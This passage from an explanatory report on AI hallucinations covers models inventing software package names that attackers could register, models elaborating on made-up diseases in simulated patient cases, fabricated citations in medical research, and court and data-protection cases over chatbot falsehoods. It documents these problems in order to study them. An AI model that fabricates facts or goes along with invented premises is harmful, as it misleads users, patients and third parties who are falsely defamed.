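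All five models invented the same 104 package names. More than half differed by one character from a real package's name, so they would be easy to mistake for it. One malicious package published under a shared name could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries block some names.

Attackers do not seem to have exploited most of this opportunity. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models invented (1.1%). At least one of these packages contained malware, but researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers out. Churilov's list of shared names accidentally became public during this period. The publicity did not detectably attract attackers, but the groups were so small that only a roughly tenfold rise would have been likely to show up. More worryingly, the models still suggested at least 23 names that had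 once belonged to malicious packages, long after the registries had removed those packages.

### Invented details in medical cases

A model may also accept a fabrication from the user and build on it. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), at Mount Sinai in New York, tested six models on 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one invented disease, sign or laboratory test among otherwise realistic details. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

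The average rate was 66%, and a cautionary prompt reduced it to 44%. GPT-4o did best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable words, made no significant difference. This fits the view that the model accepts the detail because the prompt presents it as real, an assumption that less random wording would not remove. Similarly, in PhantomBench, models fabricated more readily when asked what an invented term meant than when asked whether it existed.

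HalluLens's definitions are awkward to apply here. The case notes state that the patient has the invented condition, so repeating this is consistent with the prompt. But if the model explains what causes the condition or how to treat it, neither the prompt nor the training data supports the explanation.

The test doesn't show how often a hospital would encounter the problem, because every case contained an invented detail. Real notes are more likely to contain a misspelled drug name or an outdated term than a made-up disease. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. But an instruction to be careful reduced the share of invented details that the average model elaborated on from 66% to 44%, which gives a useful idea of how far such an instruction could be trusted at that time.

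Fabrications can also reach doctors through the research literature. Topaz and colleagues checked 30 references in a 2025 paper on a type of bladder surgery and found that 18 were fabricated. The fabricated references covered the same narrow subject as the paper and credited real urologists, so a surgeon would have had no reason to doubt them without looking them up. Neither study measured harm to patients, but Topaz warns that guideline writers could rely on evidence that does not exist.

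### Legal responsibility for invented facts

Courts have also had to decide who pays when somebody acts on a chatbot's mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man booked flights after his grandmother's death because the airline's chatbot had told him he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The chatbot's message had included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal found that a customer had no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

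*Moffatt* is weaker evidence about language models than people often assume, because the airline did not explain what kind of software the chatbot was. The chatbot could have been following an outdated script. The customer's claim did not depend on whether the chatbot had invented the policy or copied it.

*Walters v. OpenAI* had the opposite outcome, in large part because the user checked ChatGPT's answer. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the output included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters had nothing to do with the case. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and did not publish it. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, holding, among other things, that the journalist had not believed the statement, that OpenAI had warned users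 about errors and that Walters had suffered no damage. A similar case would be much harder to decide if the user had believed the claim and published it.

Data protection law offers people another route because it requires companies to keep personal data accurate, whether or not anyone acts on a mistake. In March 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it described him as a convicted murderer of two of his own children. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made it more convincing to a neighbour or employer. Such a complaint concerns factuality, so a company could not defend itself merely by showing that the model had learned the falsehood from its training data.

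### Whether people check

Surveys and case records both suggest that many people do not check the references they cite. Xu and colleagues surveyed 97 researchers and used 94 of the responses. About 41% said they copied references into their papers without checking them, and 13 of the 75 who used AI tools said they cited papers an AI had suggested without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly. The sample was small, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. Respondents may also have exaggerated their diligence, since 87% said they verified references, yet about 41% said they copied them unchecked.

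Some people check a chatbot's output by asking a chatbot, as the lawyer in *Mata* did. According to The Straits Times, a Louisiana lawyer's clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, and in May 2026 fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a course.

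Xu and colleagues showed the same 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, and asked whether each was valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing. The researchers had turned on web search through an outside service, which may not have activated the models' full search tools, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot with working search would perform. It is still a good reason to look up a reference rather than ask a model whether it is valid.

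Journals and conferences could do much of that automatically. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents strongly supported automatic reference checks at submission. The audits suggest that a failed check should prompt human review, because automatic rejection would penalise many authors whose references are valid but obscure. The checks would also miss citations of real papers that don't support the claims attached to them. Zhao and colleagues expect fabrications to be harder to catch outside science, because clinical notes and policy memos contain claims that no index lists.
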